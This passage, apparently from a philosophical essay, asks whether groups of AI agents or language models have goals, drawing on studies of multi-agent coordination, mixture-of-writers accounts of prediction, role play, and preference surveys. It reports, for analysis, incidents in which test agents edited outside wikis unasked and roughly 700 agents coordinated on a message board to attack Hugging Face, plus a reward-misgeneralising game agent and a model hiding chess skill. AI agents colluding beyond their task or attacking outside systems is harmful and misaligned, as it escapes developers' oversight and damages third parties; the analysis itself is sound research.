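Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply a similar standard to AI, ascribing a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict the group's behavior. Ascribing the goal of building a mound to a termite colony can predict much of what the colony does, even though it may be unreasonable to ascribe that goal to a single termite. They imagine a group of moderation bots that gradually shifts the political views of a social network's users, though each bot is only trying to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. The shift could be a side effect, but it would look more like a goal if the bots as a group found another way to influence users after engineers blocked the first. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of simple robots that could build structures together, but of no collective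 agent made up of advanced AI systems.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of Riedl's measures is

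The test takes the information that the group's current error gives about its next error and subtracts the sum of the information that each agent's current guess gives about that next error.

A positive score means that the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do separately. Riedl compared 200 groups of agents given plain instructions, 200 whose agents were given invented personalities, and 200 whose agents were also told to consider what the others might do. Taken together, the groups in each condition scored above zero. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a 5% significance test, no more than expected by chance, so the score is weak evidence about any particular group.

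The plain groups also show why a positive score doesn't mean a group has a goal. If every agent lowers its guess after "too high" and raises it after "too low", the total can swing back and forth in a regular pattern without getting closer to the target. The guesses of three agents, taken together, contained reliable information about the group's next error only in the third condition. Riedl interprets this as coordination directed at the goal, but these groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others. The agents also got the goal from their instructions, so the experiment tests how well they worked together, not whether a new goal had appeared.

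A group can also settle on something that its members did not favour. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 language models had to agree on one of two words, and some reached a consensus on the word that the models had initially disfavoured. That consensus would count as a goal only if there were some sign that the group would restore it if someone disturbed it. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) notes more generally that structure is easy to produce. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four rules, produces shapes that travel across the grid, although nothing in it has an objective.

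#### The agents on the wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis and began using them to share questions and answers. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, yet within a day they shared naming habits and a way of writing, which may look like the work of a collective.

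De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, show that simple copying rules can produce similar organisation without any individual or collective goal. In their model of where agents wrote, each newcomer starts a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one at random from the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits. Writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list, which makes others more likely to choose it. In the model, 8.4% of pages attract at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% in reality. A second model builds each username from pieces of recent names and invents a new piece 7% of the time. It produces 252 different pieces, and the real agents used 256.

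The crowded pages and shared names do not support a group goal under Jørgensen and colleagues' test, because a model of separate copiers already predicts them well. But the copying models do not explain why agents shared answers. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) looked for signs that sharing helped and found no robust link between coordination and progress through the test across 510 sets of agents facing the same questions. This is only weak evidence against a common goal, because a group can pursue a goal and fail, and the wiki records progress only partially. Lütje also lists explanations that the records can't separate. The agents may have acted alike because they ran on the same model, because of habits from their training data, or because they reasoned in terms of what "we" should do.

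#### The message board

An incident from July 2026 offers a stronger case for a collective goal. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 found one another on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

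Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, draws on an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to argue that the board was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Agents invented markers such as HOLD and VETO to avoid getting in one another's way. When a coordinator ran low on computing budget, it handed its work to a successor. Some agents risked ending their own runs to gather information for others, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". Grinbaum concludes that to fully explain what an agent did, we need to know not just its original task but also what other agents had assigned to it and what it had promised them.

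The handovers are the best evidence for a group goal, because a group with a goal should be able to replace a member who drops out. The sacrifices are also hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own test. But an agent can take other agents' requests into account without the group having a goal. The board had no unified procedure for making decisions, and its best-known coordinator was not the main coordinator of the attack. Some of the aims may therefore have belonged to smaller teams. Grinbaum also warns that people who retell complicated events like these tend to give them a protagonist, as journalists did when they wrote about a "hive mind".

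*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tests how such a board gets started. The researchers ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 on an offline network, and 35 of them lacked a key they needed to finish their task. Eleven of the 35 posted requests for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. When the researchers removed the obstacle, none of the 70 agents posted. So such a board seems to start with individual agents trying to do their own jobs, without any need for a collective goal. The experiment doesn't show whether a collective goal can develop later, once a board has projects and coordinators.

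*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, disagree about whether anything collective happens there, and suggests that agents may coordinate more substantially when they share a task with real consequences. But a shared task also makes it harder to tell whether a goal belongs to the group or to its members, because 1,200 agents with the same assignment will often act alike even if each is working only for itself.

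An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by letting a group of agents build up a board, then changing what serves the individuals without changing what serves the group's project. For instance, researchers could let half of the agents pass their own tests immediately. A model of separate agents, each concerned with its own task, predicts that most of those agents will stop contributing. If they continue, and the group also replaces any coordinators the researchers remove, a model of the board as one agent will predict better than a model of its parts.

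## A language model as a mixture of many writers

Unlike the agents on the message board, who could read one another's posts, most of the people who wrote a language model's training text never had any contact, and many argued for opposite things. Yet the model turns all of their writing into a single stream of text. Training a predictor is therefore a way of aggregating people who share no intention, and the details of that training help to show whose aims appear in the output.

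### How prediction combines the writers

During training, the model gets a penalty for each token equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose many texts begin the same way, and half continue with "left" and half with "right". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 1 bit every time (using logarithms to base 2). If it gives "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1 instead, the penalty is 0.15 bits for half of the texts and 3.32 bits for the other half, or 1.74 on average. The penalty therefore works as an aggregation rule without a vote, because its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continued the text in each way, whatever their reasons were.

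The text so far usually contains clues about who is writing, and a good predictor uses them. In the ideal case,

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next token | writer, text so far),

where the sum runs over all the possible writers. The first factor is the writer's weight. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common such writers are, multiplied by the probability that one of them would have produced the text so far. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives the same formula for documents that each keep to one topic, and shows that no other predictor has a lower average penalty. The amount of text needed to identify the topic grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics. So squaring the number of topics only doubles the text needed.

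A "writer" in this formula can be a person in a particular state. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) sums over speakers in such states, which include their emotions, beliefs and goals, so someone who quarrels with a neighbour in the morning and comforts a friend in the evening counts as two writers. The weights change by the same arithmetic as traders' shares of wealth in a betting market, except that a writer gains weight by being likely to have written the text.

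### Going left and going right

Suppose every training text is a list of left and right turns. Half of the writers have a destination on the left and half have one on the right, and each writer turns toward their destination 90% of the time.

Before the first turn, the predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the first turn is "left", the weight of the left-seeking writers rises to 0.9, and the probability of another "left" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two "lefts", the probability of a third is 0.89. Now suppose someone adds two "rights" to the text, and the model continues from there.

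| Text so far | Weight of left-seeking writers | Predictor's probability of "left" | A left-seeking writer's probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| left | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| left, left | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| left, left, right | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| left, left, right, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A left-seeking writer forced to go right twice would still choose left 90% of the time. The predictor's probability of "left" instead returns to 0.50, because each inserted "right" is evidence about who is writing. If the editor adds two more, the model will predict "right" as confidently as it had predicted "left". A system with a goal tends to correct a disturbance, but here the disturbance changes the goal the model appears to have.

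The predictor might still favour "left" if the text explained the disturbance. Suppose some of the training texts came from left-seeking writers who reported that the wind had blown them right. The words "the wind blew me right" would then lower those writers' weight only slightly. So a predictor can portray someone who recovers from setbacks, but only when the text indicates that such a person is writing, and it would portray a right-seeking traveller just as readily.

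The goal also disappears when we compare separate runs. Sampling each token from the predictor's probabilities produces the same distribution of texts as picking one writer at random and letting that writer produce the whole text. About half of the runs go mostly left and half mostly right. An observer could reasonably infer a goal from one run, but would find no overall preference for left or right across a thousand. Picking one writer at random is equivalent to the random-dictator voting rule, which made Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries hardest to predict as single agents.

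A program can instead take the most likely token every time. The first turn is then a tie, which a coin toss might settle as "left", and every later turn is also "left". The output is steadier than any of the writers, who each go the wrong way a tenth of the time. Its direction also becomes harder to reverse as it gets longer. After ten "lefts", an editor would have to add eleven "rights" to change it. A reader could easily mistake this for the work of a determined traveller, but the persistence comes from the rule for picking tokens and the direction from the coin toss.

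Choosing the most likely token at each step resembles majority voting, but it avoids the contradiction the three judges ran into. Suppose Adams, Brown and Clark write equal numbers of opinions, each stating whether there was a contract, whether there was a breach and whether the defendant is liable. The most likely first answer is that there was a contract, as Adams and Brown think. Clark would never have written that, so Clark's weight falls to zero. Adams and Brown disagree about the breach, so the second answer is a tie, and either answer leaves only one judge to determine the verdict. The finished opinion is consistent because all three answers match that judge's views.

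However, the order of the questions matters. If the opinions begin with the verdict, the most likely verdict is "not liable", since Brown and Clark both think so. If the verdict comes last, the model outputs "liable" half the time. A lawyer who read such an opinion as the court's collective view would be mistaken.

### Traces of the writer inside the model

Andreas tested this account with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has one author and contains ten statements. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

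Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A simple probe of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote like that kind of author 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent the kind of author, which the training data never mentioned, and that representation affected what it wrote.

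Andreas concludes that this network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect a model trained on people with incompatible beliefs to have its own belief about a given statement; the beliefs belong to the individual authors it models.

An older experiment on real text found something similar for a simple aim. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and its value predicted whether other reviews had good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Changing one number therefore changes the aim, which is the kind of evidence representationalists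 ask for and Block's machine could not supply. But the aim is that of the imagined reviewer, and the same network will write a favourable or unfavourable review of the same product depending on how the review begins.

Andreas also describes a test made up of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. A language model answered about 38% of them correctly after an ordinary introduction. That rose to 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the introduction contained conspiracy theories. So the model could score low without lacking the right answers, and a high score didn't show that it aimed to tell the truth. These models are now several years old, and Andreas stresses that they captured only fragments of their writers' aims.

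### Role play

Some people describe a model of this kind as a *simulator*, and the characters in its text as *simulacra*. On this view, the model is more like a law of physics than a person. Physical laws apply equally to a burglar and the police officer chasing him. Similarly, a model can write both characters, and may have the burglar escape if such stories usually end that way.

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, regards this as role play, but with an important difference from human acting. An actor normally knows which part they are playing, whereas a model's text is at first compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which Shanahan co-wrote, compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. A human player picks an object at the start, but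 the model may pick none and just give answers that still fit at least one object. If the user goes back a few questions and lets the model answer again, the game may end with a different object.

The comparison also applies to goals. In the left-and-right example, the traveller's intended direction isn't settled at the outset, so an observer who asks what the model was secretly aiming at is wrongly assuming that it was. Kang and colleagues point out that the same is true when a prompt describes a person by a few traits. If two runs give that person different ambitions, neither is a mistake, because the description fits many people.

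Shanahan doesn't think the distinction between role play and the real thing always matters. If a program playing an assistant sends emails, the emails are real, and there is little point in insisting that the program only pretended to intend to send them. But Shanahan regards a professed desire to survive as mere role play in simple chatbots, which have no body, personal history or lasting memory, and thinks that longer lives and persistent memories might narrow the gap between playing the role and having the desire.

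Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, defends the rival view that the whole system has a goal, but only one. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance. When he asked ChatGPT about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, it wrote that Balzac had married in Berdychiv. It also placed the bride there and recommended the town to an imaginary admirer who wanted to see where Balzac had married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. But he sees no reason to attribute a desire to inform or advise anyone, because the system has no needs that informing or advising would serve. In his view, its only desire is to play the "chat game" of producing cooperative replies.

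Frankish compares this to a chess program, whose only desire, he thinks, is to play chess. But a desire to play chess doesn't predict which legal move the program will make. To predict that, we have to assume it is trying to win, and Frankish implicitly assumes this when he adds that the program chooses moves it believes to be good. If we can attribute a desire to win to a program with no needs, then a lack of needs can't rule out a desire to inform. The chat game also fits a chatbot much better than a plain predictor. A plain predictor given the first half of a furious letter will write the second half, which isn't especially cooperative.

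Frankish argues that saying a model's goal is to predict the next word would not help an observer, who would need detailed beliefs about word sequences to predict anything. That seems right. It is also unclear whether the finished model has accurate prediction as a goal, since it doesn't act to make its predictions come true when someone edits the text.

### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that language models are a *cultural technology*, like writing, libraries or the printing press. A library can hold books that support opposite sides of a war without having a position of its own. In 2025 Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. People can use a model's answer without knowing who worked it out, just as they can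 respond to the price of tin without knowing why tin is scarce.

Comparing a language model to cultural technologies such as bureaucracies and markets fits the mixture formula, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has no goals. A bureaucracy processes information from thousands of people, and it may also be a group agent, with procedures for making decisions and correcting mistakes. A market also processes information from many people, but it isn't obviously a group agent. So we can accept that a model is a cultural technology and still ask whether it is more like a bureaucracy or a market.

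Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a stronger view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, that models are cultural technologies *and* have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because somebody wrote the original, even if the page fell into the machine by accident. Bibliotechnists have to say that a model's text gets its meaning from people in the same way, even though models write sentences that nobody has written before.

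Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnists can explain this. They imagine a simple program that replaces names in sentences with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program copies the name from one human text and the structure from another. A language model does something similar in a more complicated way. It generates intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and would have generated gibberish if trained on gibberish.

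New names are harder to explain if a language model is a mixture of many writers. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, invent a name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human writer had used it for him. A model could also draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which did not exist before. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something, which suggests that the model has intentions.

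A bibliotechnist could look for a human intention somewhere else:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* But models that skipped this stage can probably introduce names too.
- *The designers.* But two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model could refer to anything.
- *The user.* But the same request could reach the model by chance from a program that generates random prompts.
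- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights. English speakers could learn about the weather from it, yet the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense that interpretationism allows. They admit that a bibliotechnist could instead deny that the new names refer to anything.

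The Starlight example is less convincing than the picture because it is almost exactly a game of twenty questions. The model may not have settled on Robespierre when the name first appeared. We could test this by returning to that point and letting the model continue several times. If some of the descriptions fitted a different person, there was no intention to refer to Robespierre at that point. The picture avoids this difficulty because the thing to be named is already in the text.

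Even if the model does intend to name part of a picture, that intention lasts only as long as the conversation, whereas a librarian keeps the same aims after a reader leaves. In another conversation, the same model will use another name for another drawing. The argument therefore supports attributing intentions to whatever persists within a conversation, but gives much less support to attributing a lasting goal to the model as a whole.

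### Better chess than the players

A model can also be more skilful than anyone who contributed to its training data, which might suggest that it is pursuing a goal of its own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this with chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained three models to predict the text of game records from Lichess, a free chess site, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. None of the models was given the ratings, the rules or a board. Each model then played 300 games against a standard chess program set to three strengths.

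The results depended on the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a program picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each token as often as the model's probabilities specify, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest one. At 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above every player they had learned from, but the model limited to 1500 didn't exceed its limit.

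Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor can't beat its best contributor if all contributors have equal weight in every position, because its results are an average of theirs. A low temperature acts like a vote. Suppose each player finds the good move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of several mistakes. The good move is always the most likely, so the model always plays it. In the experiment, the benefit came mainly from large improvements in a small number of positions. The model limited to 1500 failed to improve, possibly because stronger players' games are less varied, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out.

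The players' own goals are enough to explain this. Nearly all of them were trying to win, and a vote among them keeps that tendency while removing much of the noise. If the same players had all been trying to lose, a model sampled at a low temperature should have lost more reliably than any of them. Zhang and colleagues claim only that errors cancel out, and say they have no evidence of new kinds of abstract reasoning.

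Later work found other ways for a model to surpass its contributors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained models on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In a second experiment, the experts wrote more often about subjects they knew. With enough experts, a model could then be almost perfect even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts. This follows from the mixture formula, since a question about law gives more weight to people who write about law. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) builds such weighting into a chess program by combining several models, each trained on the games of one grandmaster. Against a weak opponent, the combination scored 15.0 points more than the original model, while the best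 single grandmaster model scored 11.5 points more.

In a third experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two experts. No single expert could have answered them, so giving more weight to the right expert wouldn't have helped. The model still got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. More generally, predicting text can require more skill than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factorise it, which is much harder.

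A model can also have skill that it doesn't show when it imitates a weak player. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves for a given rating. The researchers chose positions where it makes a serious mistake when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. They used probes to look for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal states. The probes were about 96% accurate, with little change across ratings. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns those states into moves, and the share of best moves for the weakest players rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

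A weak human player who doesn't respond to a threat usually wants to win but hasn't noticed it. Maia-2 detects the threat and plays the losing move anyway. The retraining also taught it which moves were best, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had already computed them each time. But a system trying to win would make better use of the information it had. Maia-2's training to match the moves of players who want to win explains its behaviour much better than a desire of its own to win.

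### Where the formula stops fitting

Maia-2 uses the same internal states in two ways to produce the weak and the strong player, which also shows that a model does not contain a separate copy of each writer. The formula describes what an ideal predictor would output, but we can infer little from it about how a real one works inside.

The list of writers is also an idealisation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes experiments with networks trained on sequences from a limited number of artificial sources. In one of the two modes it identifies, the network's predictions match a mixture over every possible source, including those absent from training. A language model may likewise write as someone who never lived, with a combination of aims that no contributor had. That writer's goals still wouldn't be shared across runs, but we couldn't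 trace them to a particular person.

Real models also fail to keep to one writer. Andreas quotes a 2022 model that wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she had always made it for them when they were a child. No sensible author would write both sentences. Newer models make such mistakes far less often, but they have to learn the consistency over a long text that the formula assumes.

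Another assumption is that the writers finish before the model starts. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* points out that people copy good explanations from chatbots into articles, which may then be used to train the next model. Training would reinforce whatever produced those explanations, even if nobody intended it. Over several generations, this could favour models whose output changes what people write. On a selection account, that might eventually amount to a goal of the larger system of models, readers and developers, though the argument describes a possibility, not an observed case.

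Training after the first stage causes the largest departure from the mixture formula. Kang and colleagues compared seven plain predictors with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, using five collections of conversations. The plain predictors assigned human replies about the same probability as their own, as the formula implies. The instructed versions assigned their own replies a high probability and human replies a much lower one. Kang and colleagues suggest that in these versions the speaker's personality depends very little on the text so far. In the left-and-right example, this would be like fixing the weight of the left-seeking writers near 1 whatever the text contains, so that two inserted "rights" would leave the probability of "left" at about 0.90.

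## Where a language model's goals could be located

After developers train a model further, the traveller in its text may keep heading left no matter how many times someone inserts the word "right". That looks much more like a goal than anything done by a model trained only to predict text, but it is still unclear what has the goal. One network can hold thousands of conversations at once, and these may be directed at different goals.

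Suppose Nina asks the same chatbot to play chess in two conversations, as White in the first and as Black in the second, and copies each side's moves into the other conversation. The output in the first conversation keeps helping White, whatever Black does, and the output in the second keeps helping Black. But the network behind both conversations favours neither colour. So if anything has the goal of White winning, it is something smaller than the network.

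There are at least four candidates:

| Possible bearer | What it is | What would show that a goal belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| The network | The trained model, which is the same in every conversation | The same aim appears whichever character the network portrays |
| The assistant character | The speaker that developers train the model to portray by default | The aim recurs across conversations but disappears when the network portrays someone else |
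| The conversation | One continuing text and the computation that extends it | The aim survives setbacks within this conversation but need not appear in others |
| The agent with tools and memory | A program that runs the model repeatedly and gives it software, files and stored notes | The aim outlasts any one conversation but not the loss of the notes |

### "It only predicts tokens"

Some people would reject all four candidates on the ground that a language model only predicts tokens. Their argument needs several premises:

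1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. Training can't give a system any goal except the result that the training rewards.
3. Predicting the next token does not require aiming at anything further ahead.
4. So a language model has no goals, except perhaps accurate prediction.

The first premise is true of plain predictors but not of the chatbots people use. Developers also train chatbots by reward, using whole answers the model writes. The reward may depend on whether a piece of code runs, regardless of how improbable its text was. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) overlooks this stage. It describes models that learn only to predict human text. It also states that developers don't sample from a model while training it, but training by reward depends on such sampling.

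The second premise confuses what a process selects for with what its product pursues. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but people use contraception. Similarly, designers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. So a system trained only to predict may have goals other than prediction, or no goals. Rewarding a model for helpful answers also does not necessarily give it the goal of helping.

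The third premise has some appeal because a program picks tokens one at a time, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model could predict text better by representing what the text is about. They describe a network that learned Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. By probing its internal activity, researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained only on games that began with three of them played just as well after the fourth, so it hadn't simply memorised games. The network had a kind of map of the board, but its moves were legal and not necessarily good, so it had no evident goal of winning.

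Planning is closer to having a goal. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", features that stood for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted the idea of "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

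The earlier words in the line therefore depended on a word the model had not yet written. Reaching that word is a very small goal, but an internal state encodes it and changing that state changes the behaviour, as representationalists require. This is evidence that the goal belongs to the single conversation, and only for the length of a line. It doesn't show that the network has a goal of rhyming when it writes other kinds of text.

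Keshet also argues, correctly, that picking tokens at random from a list of probabilities is not choosing. But a random last step does not rule out a goal. A mouse on an icy floor can be trying to reach a piece of cheese even if it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time.

### A goal that lasts as long as a conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that someone who talks to a chatbot is best understood as talking to a *thread*, a series of runs of a model in which each run continues the text of the earlier ones. A thread is a better candidate than a particular computer, because one computer serves many users and a single conversation may move between computers. Nina's chess games illustrate why a thread is also a better candidate than the network.

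Chalmers attributes *quasi-desires* to threads. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour makes sense as that of a thing that desires it. Nina's first conversation has a quasi-desire for White to win. The term leaves open whether a real desire needs more, such as consciousness. An interpretationist will say that a quasi-desire is a desire, while a representationalist will want to look inside the network before calling it a desire.

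Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar proposal for a different reason. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal in different ways. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious objection to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. One possible answer is that every session creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and doesn't care about the poem the same model wrote yesterday. Another is that the model has a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its statements vary because they don't always match its beliefs.

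The first answer needs a limit, because if observers could declare a new agent whenever the behaviour changed, no amount of instability would count as evidence against a goal. A conversation is a reasonable unit because its text carries over from one step to the next, whatever the model does. If White's moves in Nina's first game became aimless after she mentioned her lunch, that would be evidence against a goal in that conversation, and we couldn't dismiss it by saying that a second agent had taken over.

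Goldstein and Levinstein think models clearly have internal representations of the world, but that it is still undecided whether their dispositions to act are stable enough for beliefs and desires. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in a 2025 book-length defence of AI minds. They infer that models have beliefs and desires from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions. This inference depends heavily on what "answer" means, since a ticket machine in some sense answers a request for the fare to Leeds without wanting anything. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot's answers are far more flexible than the machine's, but that again raises the question of how stable the chatbot's behaviour is.

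#### Does anything persist between replies?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a language model gives only the illusion of a lasting conversation partner. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each compute one of three successive replies, and only the written record connects them. Birch compares this to a doctor who continues a patient's treatment using a predecessor's notes, which doesn't make the two doctors one person.

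In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the two data centres are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories. They also think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place, because it exists in the conversation between the user and the model. On their view, what matters is that its earlier states affect its later ones. For example, if a user scolds the assistant for being condescending, it may apologise at length when it slips again, wherever the computation takes place. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

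When every data centre runs the same network, the case for continuity is stronger than the comparison with doctors suggests, because it is as if the new doctor received the old doctor's thoughts as well as the notes. Given the same text, the computer in Virginia will compute practically the same internal activity as the one in Vancouver, including any plan that had formed while the model was writing. But if the service passes the conversation to a smaller model halfway through, an unwritten plan may disappear. Nina could test for this by switching models in the middle of a game and checking whether White still carries out an attack it had been preparing.

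### Is there a player behind the character?

Goals attributed to a conversation might instead belong to something playing a character in it. Keeling and Street consider this possibility using a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard who follows her. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her wish to keep order at court, so by interpretationist standards she may seem to have a mind.

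But an observer can predict the game just as well from the minds of the two players, who want to keep the game going and have beliefs about their characters. This explanation needs two minds instead of four. It also covers more cases, such as when Roberta does something absurdly out of character and Callum stops the game to complain. So the queen's goals are only part of what Roberta imagines.

Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because it has no single player like Roberta, since several models may contribute to one conversation. They also cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, models with further training behave much like plain predictors. They argue, too, that the character is more than the user's fantasy. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball, Wilson. If Chuck's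 brother joined him, the two men would have no reason to agree on what Wilson wants, whereas two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out. Keeling and Street do not try to prove interpretationism, but they conclude that if it is true, the character plausibly has beliefs and desires.

Their case against a player is weaker than their case against Wilson. Several copies of one network could share a disposition, just as two actors can both be vain, and the evidence from Marks and colleagues is early. We could detect a player if it pushed different characters towards the same result, as Roberta's sense of humour might turn up in every part she plays. If a network wrote an assistant, a pirate and an angry customer, and all three kept steering readers towards the same product, we would have good reason to attribute that aim to the network.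 Without such a pattern, the aims belong to the characters.

The goals of individual conversations also don't establish a goal of the assistant character in general. "The assistant wants to help" may only mean that in each conversation the assistant wants to help its own user. This is an each-member reading, like "nurses want their patients to recover". Two users on opposite sides of a lawsuit can each get devoted help from the same assistant without either conversation having the goal of increasing the total amount of help in the world.

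### Consistent answers about what is better

A ranking of outcomes that stayed the same in every conversation would be evidence for something that lasts beyond a single conversation. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a ranking by writing about 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asking various models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, so that the larger the difference between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely a model was to choose the outcome with the higher utility.

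If a model chose between outcomes by tossing a coin, its choices among any three would form a cycle 25% of the time, in two of the eight possible patterns. Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1% for the largest models, and larger models were generally more consistent. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones.

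These results depend partly on how the researchers asked the questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and treated a model as indifferent if it always picked the first option, though this could instead be a bias toward whichever option comes first. In the same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that a model's apparent values in surveys of this kind can shift when only the format of the answer changes. A model that must choose between two lives will produce a ranking, even if it would have called them equal given that option.

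Consistency can also come from the writers of the training text. Nearly everyone would rather lose a pen than a hand, so a model that copied the majority's answers would rarely give inconsistent answers to such questions. The town committee's preferences formed a cycle only because its members disagreed in an unusual pattern. Low rates of cycling therefore don't distinguish a model with its own preferences from one that summarizes many people's preferences well.

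Even if we take the answers at face value, they are evidence mainly about the assistant character, because that character is the one who answers when someone questions a chatbot. To extend the result to the network, researchers would have to find the same odd exchange rate between lives when the network writes as a judge, a novelist or a football fan. They would also need to show that this exchange rate affects what the model does, since a person's survey answers tell us little about their goals if the person acts differently.

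### A model with tools and a notebook

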